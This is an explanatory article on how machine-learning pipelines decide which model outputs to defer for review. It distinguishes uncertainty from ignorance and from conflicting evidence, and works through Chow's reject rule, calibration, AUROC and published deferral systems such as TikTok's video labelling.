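# Telling ignorance from conflict when deciding which model outputs to review

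## Background: how model outputs are sent for review

Many organisations that use machine-learning models to label content or answer questions accept only the outputs that look reliable and send the rest to a person or to a slower, more capable model. Researchers call this deferral. Organisations usually decide whether to accept or defer an output based on its confidence score, a single number that should track the probability that the output is correct.

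In the ordinary pipeline, a model gives an answer with a score, and a rule either accepts the answer or sends it for review. The score may be low because the model has very little evidence about the case (ignorance), or because it has plenty of evidence that points to incompatible answers (conflict). The score can be identical in the two situations. Whether they are worth telling apart depends on whether a reviewer would handle them differently, and on whether any method can separate them reliably enough to justify the effort.

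### From an input to a confidence score

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of candidate answers, only one of which can be right. Take a social platform that sorts posts into "allowed", "harassment" and "spam". For each post the model computes one raw score z per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1 after the exponential. Their total is 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67 for allowed, 0.24 for harassment and 0.09 for spam. A language model runs the same calculation over its whole vocabulary each time it produces the next piece of text. If the prompt asks for one of three label words, the probabilities of those words can play the part of the classifier's. (Longer answers need other methods.)

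Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the post contains, so even a photograph of static gets a full set of probabilities.

The simplest confidence score is the largest of the probabilities, here 0.67. A common alternative is entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account and rises as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits, while three equal probabilities have 1.58 bits, the maximum for three labels. Entropy can distinguish cases that have the same top probability. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have 1.5 bits.

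Neither number is much use unless it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.80 to a hundred posts is calibrated at that level if it labels 80 of them correctly, and overconfident if it labels only 60 correctly. But calibration is a property of groups of posts, and a calibrated model may still be no help to a reviewer. For example, a classifier that is right on 70% of posts and reports 0.70 for every post is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its score to choose which posts to check.

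### Accepting, deferring and keeping count

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the methods for acting on such scores. It defines a selective predictor as a model f paired with a selection function g, which releases the model's prediction when the confidence score exceeds a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Suppose the moderation model labels ten posts, which the table lists in order of decreasing confidence.

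| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Without deferral, the model labels seven of the ten posts correctly. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers six of them, so its coverage, the share of cases it answers without deferral, is 60%. Five of those six labels are right, for a selective accuracy of 83%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 increases selective accuracy to 100% but reduces coverage to 30%. Every threshold trades review time for accuracy, though not always at a steady rate, because any threshold low enough to accept the posts scored just below 0.90 also accepts the wrong label at 0.90.

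AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure for comparing confidence scores without choosing a threshold. In this setting, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. The table has three wrong labels and seven right ones, which make 21 pairs. The wrong label at 0.90 has lower confidence than three of the right ones, the wrong label at 0.60 than six, and the wrong label at 0.50 than all seven. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.76. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence score in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

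Coverage, selective accuracy and AUROC don't measure what happens after deferral. A wrong label that the threshold holds back counts as a success, even if the reviewer also gets it wrong or has no way of getting it right. For deferral to people, Ruggieri and Pugnana give a fuller objective, which adds the human's loss on the deferred cases to the model's loss on the rest. The human loss can be above zero even for correct answers, because it can include the cost of asking an expert. They also point out that asking may be worthwhile because the expert can draw on knowledge and information that the model lacks, such as a further medical test.

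### A pipeline in use: short videos

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that TikTok runs to label short videos. The models are multimodal, meaning they take in images as well as text. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video counts as clickbait under a written guideline. For each question, the model returns a probability of "yes". The system accepts "yes" if the probability is above an upper threshold and "no" if it is below a lower one, and it sends anything in between to a human annotator. If the annotator agrees with the model, the label stands. Otherwise, a second annotator labels the video and the system takes the majority of the three labels.

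With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 (invented here for illustration), a video at 0.97 would never reach a person. A video at 0.60 would go to an annotator, who would bring in a colleague after answering "no".

Once running, the system saved 27% of human labour for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. Chen and colleagues define this saving as the largest share of videos that the model can label while overall quality stays at least as good as with human labelling alone. That standard is not especially high, because human reviewers also make mistakes. On suggestive content, their labels reached an F1 score of 0.730, where F1 combines the share of violations that annotators catch with the share of their flags that are correct. The labels are used to train other models and to estimate how common a problem is. They do not by themselves remove anyone's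 video, so the stakes of each label are lower than they might seem.

For more subjective issues, a stricter variant has the model and one human label every video, and another human settles disagreements. TikTok's team decided against replacing the remaining humans with more models because a second or third model tends to give the same label as the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

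Review by a different kind of model can still help. In one experiment, a fast classifier labelled every video, and an agent, a language model that can call tools over several steps, relabelled only those with middling probabilities. On suggestive content, the classifier alone was right 71.0% of the time, the agent alone 79.0%, and the combination 82.4%. The combination also uses less compute than running the agent on every video. At about 200,000 videos a day, the agent alone would take 83.5 GPU-hours and the classifier alone 11.1.

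The agent's tools are the part of the system most relevant to ignorance and conflict, because they address different problems. The agent can enlarge a region of a frame, look up examples that people have already labelled, or read a longer version of a vague rule. Enlarging the frame helps when the decisive detail is too small to make out, as in a case study of a blurry nightclub scene. The longer definition helps when the detail is clear but the rule's wording is not. The system uses a probability to decide which videos to send to the agent, and that probability does not distinguish between these cases, so the agent has to work out what is missing. Sometimes none of the tools can supply it. For example, the system does not analyse sound, so the agent cannot detect a violation in the audio track.

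### How often models guess

The TikTok system does not leave the decision to defer to the model. Chatbot users, however, often have to rely on the model to say when it does not know, and models vary enormously in how often they do so. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests each model on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and allows it to decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. In effect, this measures how often the model guesses when it does not know.

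Two successive versions of Google's Gemini model differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the newer version answered 53% of the questions correctly, about the same as its predecessor, while its hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50%. Each version failed to answer about 47% of the questions correctly, so the older one gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions and the newer one to about 24%. If partial answers count as deferrals, coverage dropped from about 94% to 77%, and selective accuracy rose from about 56% to 69%. The improvement came almost entirely from deferring on more of the questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

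A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is capable. In a September 2026 ranking, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and a model could reach zero by refusing every question. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low rate either. After Google released a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, but Carbon ahead on the benchmark's main index, by 54 to 46. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals neutral, so Carbon must have given fewer wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate.

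These rates may not carry over to a moderation queue. The benchmark tests factual recall with questions designed to be unambiguous, so a model that gets one wrong usually lacks a fact. Moderators, however, see many posts where the right label is in doubt even though all the facts are available.

### Two posts with one score

Suppose two posts arrive in the queue with the three labels. The first is a damaged image file that shows only a grey smear and has no caption. The second is a cheerful photo from a birthday party, with text across it telling the guest of honour that nobody wanted them there. It might be bullying or a joke between old friends.

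The model gives both posts the same probabilities: 0.50 for allowed, 0.40 for harassment and 0.10 for spam. For the smear, the model has little to go on besides the mix of labels in its training data, and the probabilities roughly match that mix. For the party photograph, they result from a conflict between the picture and the words. Real outputs would seldom match to the second decimal, but the exact match makes the difficulty plain. Any score computed from these three numbers alone, such as the top probability (0.50) or the entropy (1.36 bits), is the same for both posts. Better calibration would not help, because 0.50 may already be the correct share of such posts that turn out to be allowed.

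With a threshold of 0.80, the pipeline defers both posts, which seems correct but incomplete. Under TikTok's procedure, each would then go to an annotator, and perhaps to a second one. That is a sensible use of annotators' time for the party photograph, particularly if they know the policy well or can see how the two people usually talk to each other. They could probably add little for the damaged file, because they would see the same grey smear and a majority vote would only count their guesses. Requesting the original file might resolve that case in seconds, but requesting a fresh copy of the party photograph would not help. This raises the question of whether the two posts should go to the same place.

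## What ignorance and conflict mean

The two posts differ in the same way as two coins. One coin landed heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. The other comes from a shop that sells trick coins, and nobody has ever tossed it. Most people would put the chance of heads at 0.5 for both, but for the untossed coin that figure only means they have no reason to favor either side.

The two estimates change by different amounts after new tosses. Suppose each coin lands heads in nine of its next ten tosses. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all possible biases as equally likely at the start, puts the chance of another head at (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The estimate for the new coin rises from 0.5 to 10/12, or 0.83. The estimate for the tested coin rises only to 510/1,012, or 0.504. Nobody could have told from the original 0.5 which coin had been tested. *Positioning belief functions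 among uncertainty theories* (Dubois, 2019) gives this as one reason why a single probability distribution is a poor way to represent incomplete information.

A third coin is under a cup. Two usually reliable witnesses saw it land, and one reports heads while the other reports tails. The sensible probability of heads is again 0.5, but this time there is strong, conflicting evidence about the toss itself.

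Researchers call the list of candidate answers the frame and write it Θ. Ignorance is uncertainty that comes from having little evidence to distinguish between the candidates. Conflict is uncertainty that comes from substantial evidence for incompatible candidates. Ignorance can occur even when there is plenty of data. A sharp photograph of a sealed envelope contains millions of pixels, but none of them help determine whether the letter inside is an invoice or a threat.

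Evidence often narrows the answer to a few candidates without helping to choose among them, which is called partial ignorance. *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) gives the example of a car whose sensor has detected a pedestrian or a vehicle, without indicating which. Dividing the probability equally between the two would give "pedestrian" one half. If the engineers then split "vehicle" into "car" and "motorcycle", dividing it equally among the three would give "pedestrian" one third, although nobody has learned anything about pedestrians. Dubois, Prade and Smets (1996) argue that expressing partial ignorance about an event takes two numbers, which in Denœux's terms are how far the evidence supports the event and how far it is compatible with it.

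Papers use different terms for ignorance and conflict. *InfoGatherer* (2026) calls partial ignorance "imprecision", while *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023) calls it "confusion", which is easy to mistake for conflict. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) uses "vacuity" for ignorance and "dissonance" for uncertainty due to conflicting evidence.

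The new coin is a clear case of ignorance and the covered coin of conflict, but the tested coin is harder to classify. If each past toss counts as evidence about the next one, 500 tosses favour heads and 500 favour tails, which is conflict. Dubois would object, because he lists randomness, incompleteness and inconsistency as separate origins of uncertainty, and the tested coin is only random. But the wider sense of conflict suits classifiers, whose evidence about a new post consists largely of the labels on similar posts in the training data. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) also gives it some mathematical support, representing maximal conflict between two classes as an equal split of belief, which is also how an ordinary probability represents a fair coin. Conflict in this wider sense can come from chance or from contradiction, and the difference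 matters a good deal to whether it can be resolved.

### Two reasons to refuse an answer

Engineers made a similar distinction when they built classifiers that could decline to answer. In 1957 Chow defined ambiguity rejection, an older name for the confidence threshold, which withholds the answer when the largest class probability is too low. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added distance rejection, which withholds the answer when the input lies where the training data are too sparse, whatever the class probabilities. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) applied both rules to sensor readings from cars. The system declined to answer for ambiguity when no class had a probability above 0.7, and for distance when the estimated density of the data fell below 0.02.

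In a simplified version with one measurement, readings from fresh converters follow a bell curve centred on 0, and readings from aged ones follow a bell curve centred on 3. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds of converter are equally common. A reading of 1.5 gives each class a probability of 0.5. The density there is 0.13, so the system has plenty of relevant data and refuses because of ambiguity. A reading of 10 is far from all the data, with a density of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but it is so much closer to 3 than to 0 that the probability of "aged" rounds to 1.00. A confidence threshold would accept that label, and only the distance rule would reject it.

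In this example ambiguity rejection catches conflict and distance rejection catches ignorance, but the real converter data did not divide as neatly. Boatas and colleagues had readings from only one fresh and one aged reference converter, because ageing more of them on a test bench would have cost too much. The two sets of readings were well separated, and readings from half-worn converters would fall in the gap between them. Halfway across such a gap, the class probabilities can be as even as they are where classes overlap, so a low top probability may also be a sign of ignorance. Even without readings from the gap, the engineers knew that a half-worn converter still counts as good, and they marked out part of the gap accordingly.

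The words "conflict" and "ignorance" appear in a 2008 paper on classification by pairwise comparison. Hüllermeier and Brinker, in *Learning Valued Preference Structures for Solving Classification Problems*, speak of conflict when there is evidence for two or more classes at once, and of ignorance when no class has any support. They train a model for every ordered pair of classes. One model gives a score r₁₂, between 0 and 1, for the claim that class 1 is at least as likely as class 2, and another gives r₂₁ for the reverse claim. A common scheme then sets:

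conflict = r₁₂ × r₂₁

ignorance = (1 − r₁₂) × (1 − r₂₁)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a conflict of 0.72 and an ignorance of 0.02. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give a conflict of 0.02 and an ignorance of 0.72. The usual shortcut in pairwise classification is to train one model per pair and set r₂₁ to 1 − r₁₂. Conflict and ignorance then both equal r₁₂ × (1 − r₁₂) for every input. Training a second model to produce r₂₁ allows them to differ.

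Hüllermeier and Brinker consider all the models that fit the training data and define ignorance by how much those models' predictions for the new input vary. If the boundary between two classes has to be a straight line, an isolated point may be easy to classify, because every line that fits the data leaves it on the same side. If the boundary can be more flexible, different boundaries that fit the data may put the same point on different sides. Ignorance therefore depends on the modeller's assumptions as well as the data, whereas distance rejection equates it with sparse data.

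In a later survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues sort refusals into novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike the training data. Such inputs may come from a broken sensor, a deliberate attack or a change in the world since training. Novelty overlaps with ignorance but is not the same thing. The isolated point beside a straight boundary is novel but easy, and a blurred photograph may be familiar to a model trained on many of them.

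In the survey, ambiguity rejection applies to regions where the model fails to capture the true relation between inputs and labels. Classes may overlap there, which corresponds to conflict, or the model may be too simple for the task, such as when it draws a straight boundary where the true one is curved. The second cause is neither ignorance nor conflict, since the model may be unable to use evidence that is ample and consistent. A reviewer can correct such errors one at a time, but replacing the model would be better.

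A refusal alone doesn't show whether it came from ignorance or conflict. *Set-valued classification* (2021) points out that, when a classifier can return a set of labels, a single rejection symbol stands for both an empty set and a set of several labels.

### Whether more evidence would help

Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the process that produces the data, such as the toss of a coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Many authors add that more data can reduce only the epistemic part. Conflict is aleatoric for the tested coin and ignorance is epistemic for the new one, but conflict is not always aleatoric. The coin under the cup has already landed, so the conflict about it comes from a lack of knowledge, and anyone can end it by lifting the cup.

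Published work disagrees on whether more data can reduce conflict. Hüllermeier and Brinker describe conflict as the part of the uncertainty that no further data can reduce. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, classify both conflict and ignorance as epistemic, and therefore reducible, citing a 2020 work by Denœux and colleagues. But the diagram in Denœux's 2026 lecture labels the region where two classes overlap "high aleatory uncertainty" and reserves "epistemic" for the region far from the data, so citing him doesn't settle the question.

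Much of the dispute arises because "conflict" is used for different things. Hüllermeier and Brinker use it for cases where there are enough examples to identify the correct model, but that model still supports two classes. Huang and colleagues use it for contradictions within a single case. In one of their examples, a model correctly recognises both the text in an image and the scene behind it, but the two don't fit together. More training examples might not reduce the first kind of conflict at all, while one more fact about the image might resolve the second.

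It therefore helps to ask what new data could be collected. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the kinds of data someone can collect. Suppose a single hidden coin toss sets every label at place B, while the labels at place A are random and unrelated to the toss. All the training data come from A, but the question is about B. The uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of the toss would know the answer. A million more examples from A would not reduce it, though one example from B would remove it. This gives three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

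The party photograph fits the last description. Another 100,000 labelled party photographs might only confirm that two in five pictures of this sort are harassment, but a reviewer who can read the messages between the two people could decide the case in a minute. The conflict is irreducible for the team that trains the model but reducible for that reviewer, and the decision to defer should depend on what the reviewer can resolve.

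Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the choice of model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), what one model treats as irreducible noise may be explainable variation in a richer model that tracks more variables. *Position* (2025) describes two schools that draw opposite conclusions from this. One calls such uncertainty aleatoric because no model in the chosen class would reduce it, and the other says it is not aleatoric because a better class of models would.

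Some conflict disappears without any new facts. A policy might state that telling a named person nobody wants them there counts as harassment, whatever the sender meant. The party photograph then has a clear label, though nobody knows more about the party than before. Other conflict may remain even with more information. If the policy depends on whether the message was a joke, and the guest of honour and the friends sincerely disagree about that, the full message history may not settle it. Similarly, nobody without special instruments can predict the next toss of the tested coin with accuracy better than 0.5.

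### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to cases that a review queue might plausibly contain.

| Case | Ignorance? | Conflict? | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred photo of an animal | Yes, often partial | Not usually | A sharper photo |
| A clear photo of a sofa bed, with "sofa" and "bed" as the labels | No | Yes | A better definition of the labels |
| Two reliable sources that contradict each other | No | Yes | A better source, or a check that both describe the same event |
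| "When did she resign?", asked about an article on two women | Yes, about what the question means | Not in the evidence | Asking which woman |
| "Name a desert animal" | No | No | Nothing, as any right answer will do |
| Reviewers who disagree about the rule | Not about the post | Yes, over how to read the rule | A decision by whoever is in charge of the rule |
| A confident error | No sign of it | No sign of it | Spot checks of accepted outputs |

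A classifier could mistake the blurred photo for a case of conflict, even though it looks like the easiest row. Suppose its training data include thousands of grey smears with assorted labels. If it counts the labels of similar inputs, it will find plenty of evidence for each candidate. Dubois separates generic knowledge, which concerns a population, from singular evidence, which concerns one case. The classifier has plenty of generic knowledge about smears, but a reviewer needs singular evidence about this one. There is none, so for routing purposes the photo is a case of ignorance.

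Sources that contradict each other may both be right, because they may be describing different things. For example, two accounts of a robbery that differ on the colour of the getaway car may describe two robberies. In *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, Schubert deals with reports that don't make clear which event they refer to. He treats conflict within a group of reports as evidence against grouping them together, which helps to sort them by event.

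The question about the resignation is different because the dates of both resignations may be certain, while it is unclear which woman the user means. Whether a model can detect this ambiguity depends on the information it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) discusses a question that fits two films of *The Jungle Book*. A model with information about both films can arrive at two readings and two answers, but a model with information about only one has a single reading available, even though the question is just as ambiguous. Even a model with the information for both readings may settle on one and answer with apparent confidence, as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports.

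All the definitions assume that exactly one candidate is right, but "Name a desert animal" has several correct answers, including camel, scorpion and fennec fox. Dubois warns against confusing two uses of a set. A set can list things that are all true at once, such as English and French as the languages a person speaks. It can also list possibilities of which only one is true, as in his example of a person whose nationality at birth is either English or French, but nobody has found out which. A model that divides its probability among several desert animals has a set of the first kind, so reviewers have nothing to fix. Automatic checks can miss this. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an error predictor trained on the variety of a model's answers assigned a 73.8% chance of error to a question with at least two valid answers.

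Disagreement among reviewers is hard to interpret from their votes alone. An even split on a post may mean that half the reviewers are sure it breaks the rule and half are sure it doesn't, or that all of them find it borderline and picked a side because the form required one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that when people compare two options, their binary choices alone cannot support decisions that depend on the kind of disagreement behind them. A "can't decide" button, or a box for the reviewer's reason, would provide some of the missing information.

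Measuring ignorance and conflict can catch only one of the two kinds of confident error. The converter reading of 10 had a probability near 1 because the score hid the lack of data, which a separate measure of ignorance would reveal. But when a scam message perfectly copies a bank's logo, wording and web address, there is plenty of evidence and all of it favours "genuine". A method that measures how much evidence there is, or how much it conflicts, would find nothing wrong. Catching that message takes new evidence, perhaps from a call to the bank.

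### Both at once, and what counts as a source

Ignorance and conflict can also occur together. If the new coin lands heads once and tails once, the evidence is both scant and evenly split. Similarly, if half of the text on the party photograph has been cropped away, the remaining words clash with the cheerful scene, but the missing words might explain why. It would help a reviewer to find the uncropped photograph before judging the clash. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that measures signs of ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence in a language model's internal states. The tool allows for mixed cases because a low value for one of these cannot cancel a high value for another in the combined score.

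Whether there is any conflict to find depends on what counts as a separate source. If one model processes images and another processes text, they might give the party photograph confident but opposite labels. A single model that takes in both might give the same post one middling probability, which leaves no record of a disagreement.

Suppose ten networks trained on the same data split five to five over a post, each with high confidence. By Hüllermeier and Brinker's definition this is ignorance, because all ten networks fit the data so far and further examples could rule some of them out. That describes the split better than conflict does, because the networks, unlike ten witnesses, all draw on the same evidence. But the size of the split may not measure how much the data leave undecided. Young proves that under some common training conditions it reflects the training procedure instead.

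Counting one source several times can also make ignorance disappear too early. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) gives an example with repeated tosses of one object. Dempster's rule, a standard formula for combining evidence, produced precise beliefs about the outcomes when some ignorance should have remained. The rule requires distinct and independent bodies of evidence. The tosses were independent of one another, but they shared the same source of uncertainty. TikTok's team had a similar worry about adding more models to its labelling system.

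## A single confidence threshold: when it suffices and when it misleads

A pipeline that compares one score with one threshold treats ignorance and conflict alike. Under certain conditions this does no harm, because no rule that separates the two could do better. The argument goes back to Chow, who introduced ambiguity rejection. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct answers separately to find the best design for a machine that recognises printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) sets out the best rule for rejecting a case and the general relation between errors and rejections.

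### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs a platform 50, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the model's label is right, the average costs are:

accepting the label: 50 × (1 − p)

sending it for review: 5

Accepting is cheaper when 1 − p is less than 5/50, that is, when p is above 0.9. Accepting a label costs 2 on average if it has a 0.96 chance of being right, and 15 if it has a 0.70 chance. At exactly 0.9, accepting and reviewing cost the same.

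Only the ratio of the review cost to the error cost matters, and here it is 0.1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of classes: if an error costs 1 and a review costs c, send a case to review when its largest class probability is at most 1 − c. Because c can differ between cases, a platform might use a higher threshold for posts that a reviewer can check in seconds. With three labels, the largest probability is never below one third, so the platform should review nothing if a review costs more than two thirds as much as an error.

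The probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a c of 0.2, where the rule accepts the label whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. At a threshold of 0.9, a model output of 0.99 that should have been 0.93 still leads to the right decision.

Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated without labels from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. For example, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 removes outputs that are wrong 9% to 10% of the time. Adding up the expected errors removed at each such step, from the current threshold to 1, gives the expected errors among all the accepted outputs.

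### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that p is trustworthy, that there is only one fallback, that all errors are equally costly, and that every review has the same cost and quality. If all of this holds, the kind of uncertainty is irrelevant, because p is the only property of a case that affects the cost of accepting or reviewing it. The damaged image file and the party photograph both had a top probability of 0.50, so accepting either label would cost 25 and reviewing it would cost 5, even though one is a case of ignorance and the other of conflict.

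Real reviewers are unlikely to do equally well on both images. Suppose they are right about the party photograph 90% of the time but can only guess about the grey smear, so they are right half the time. Reviewing the photograph costs 5 + 50 × 0.1 = 10, and reviewing the smear costs 5 + 50 × 0.5 = 30. Since accepting either label costs 25, the platform should review the photograph and accept the label on the smear. Requesting the original file might cost even less, but that would be a second fallback.

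Calibration is also not enough to make p trustworthy. Suppose a model reports 0.88 for 200 outputs and 176 of them are right. The score is calibrated, and the rule sends all 200 for review at a cost of 1,000. But suppose half of the outputs rest on scant evidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half rest on conflicting evidence and are right 96% of the time. Reviewing only the first half costs 500, and the four errors in the second half cost 200, for a total of 700. Knowing the kind of uncertainty helps here because the 0.88 score doesn't reflect the difference in accuracy between the two halves. If the scores were 0.80 for the first half and 0.96 for the second, a single threshold would be enough.

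*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if labels scored 0.9 are right 97% of the time for spam but only 80% of the time for harassment, the platform could accept spam labels at a lower score than harassment labels. Separate thresholds correct for errors that vary by class, but not for errors that vary with the kind of uncertainty within a class.

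### A threshold with a good score

How much review a threshold saves depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight scores for answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which a passage contains the answer, and the rest from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The model answered 81% of the 10,705 test questions correctly.

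The best score came from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. After the model finishes an answer, its final layer holds 2,304 numbers for the last token, or piece of text. The probe standardises these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant and converts the total into a probability. Alves and Vermeersch trained the probe on about 75,000 answers that a program had graded against reference answers, and left the language model unchanged.

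The table shows the share of answers that five of the scores could automate while keeping the automated answers at a target accuracy.

| Score | AUROC | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier that sees only the text (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
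| Grade from the same model in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the 95% target, 43% of the answers left for reviewers are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the probe helps reviewers spend their time on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Chow's costs help to choose between the targets. Per 100 answers, accepting everything would cost 950 and reviewing everything would cost 500. With the probe, the 95% target costs about 345 (155 for errors and 190 for reviews), the 97% target costs about 366, and the 90% target costs 500, the same as reviewing everything. Chow's 0.9 is a minimum for each accepted answer, so a group that averages only 90% includes many answers that were not worth accepting.

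The model's stated confidence came last even though it was among the best calibrated scores. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the probe. But it took only eight different values across all the test answers, and these clustered near the model's overall accuracy, so no threshold could pick out a very reliable group. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines the two properties:

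Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

Here the calibration error uses squared gaps, and resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different scores. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy and is about 0.15 for the probe (0.81 × 0.19). The probe had a calibration error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064, which gives a Brier score of about 0.16, no better than reporting the average accuracy for every answer. The probe was underconfident, so a threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the calibration error almost to zero and the Brier score to 0.09. Because it left the order of the answers unchanged, it could not fix the stated confidence, whose resolution was only 0.012.

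The probe did less well on six new question-answering datasets, where the model was right 65% of the time. Its coverage at the three targets fell to 39.1%, 20.7% and 9.0%. These figures are optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds on the same answers they used for the test. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Still, no other score allowed more than 0.4% of the new answers to be automated at the 95% target.

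These results come from one small model and almost entirely from questions with an answer in the passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the model's own grading had 0.66, which is too close to rank them. However, the probe has the advantage of learning from right and wrong answers, so it could in principle pick up any difference between ignorance and conflict that affects accuracy, as in the example of the 200 outputs.

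### Scores that mislead

A sensible threshold can work badly if the score is on the wrong scale. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of steel into six kinds of surface defect. The system sends an image to a person if its confidence is below 0.90 or if the top two probabilities are less than 0.10 apart. The classifier labelled 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the rule sent 237 of the 270 for review.

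| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 51% | 12 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 80% | 223 |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 93% | 33 |

With a review costing 5 and an error 50, the reviews would cost 1,185, while accepting every label would cost 100. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews, but the engineers would have needed labelled examples, preferably from the factory, to find it. Accuracy on clean test images is a poor guide to accuracy on a production line. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy fell to 88% at the mildest setting and 39% at the next.

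Language models can report their own confidence, but they use the scale differently. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models label teachers' messages to an AI platform using 72 codes, then compared the labels with those of trained coders. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9, so a threshold set there would send all its labels for review. Its confidence was still informative, because agreement with the coders rose from 27% at the low end of its range to 64% at the top. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely reported confidence below 0.7, and its agreement with the coders barely changed between 0.5 and 0.9. Claude Opus 4.8 used the scale much better, with agreement rising from 17% in its lowest confidence band to 83% at 0.9 and above.

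Agreement with human coders is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though. An independent expert who compared labels without knowing their source preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%.

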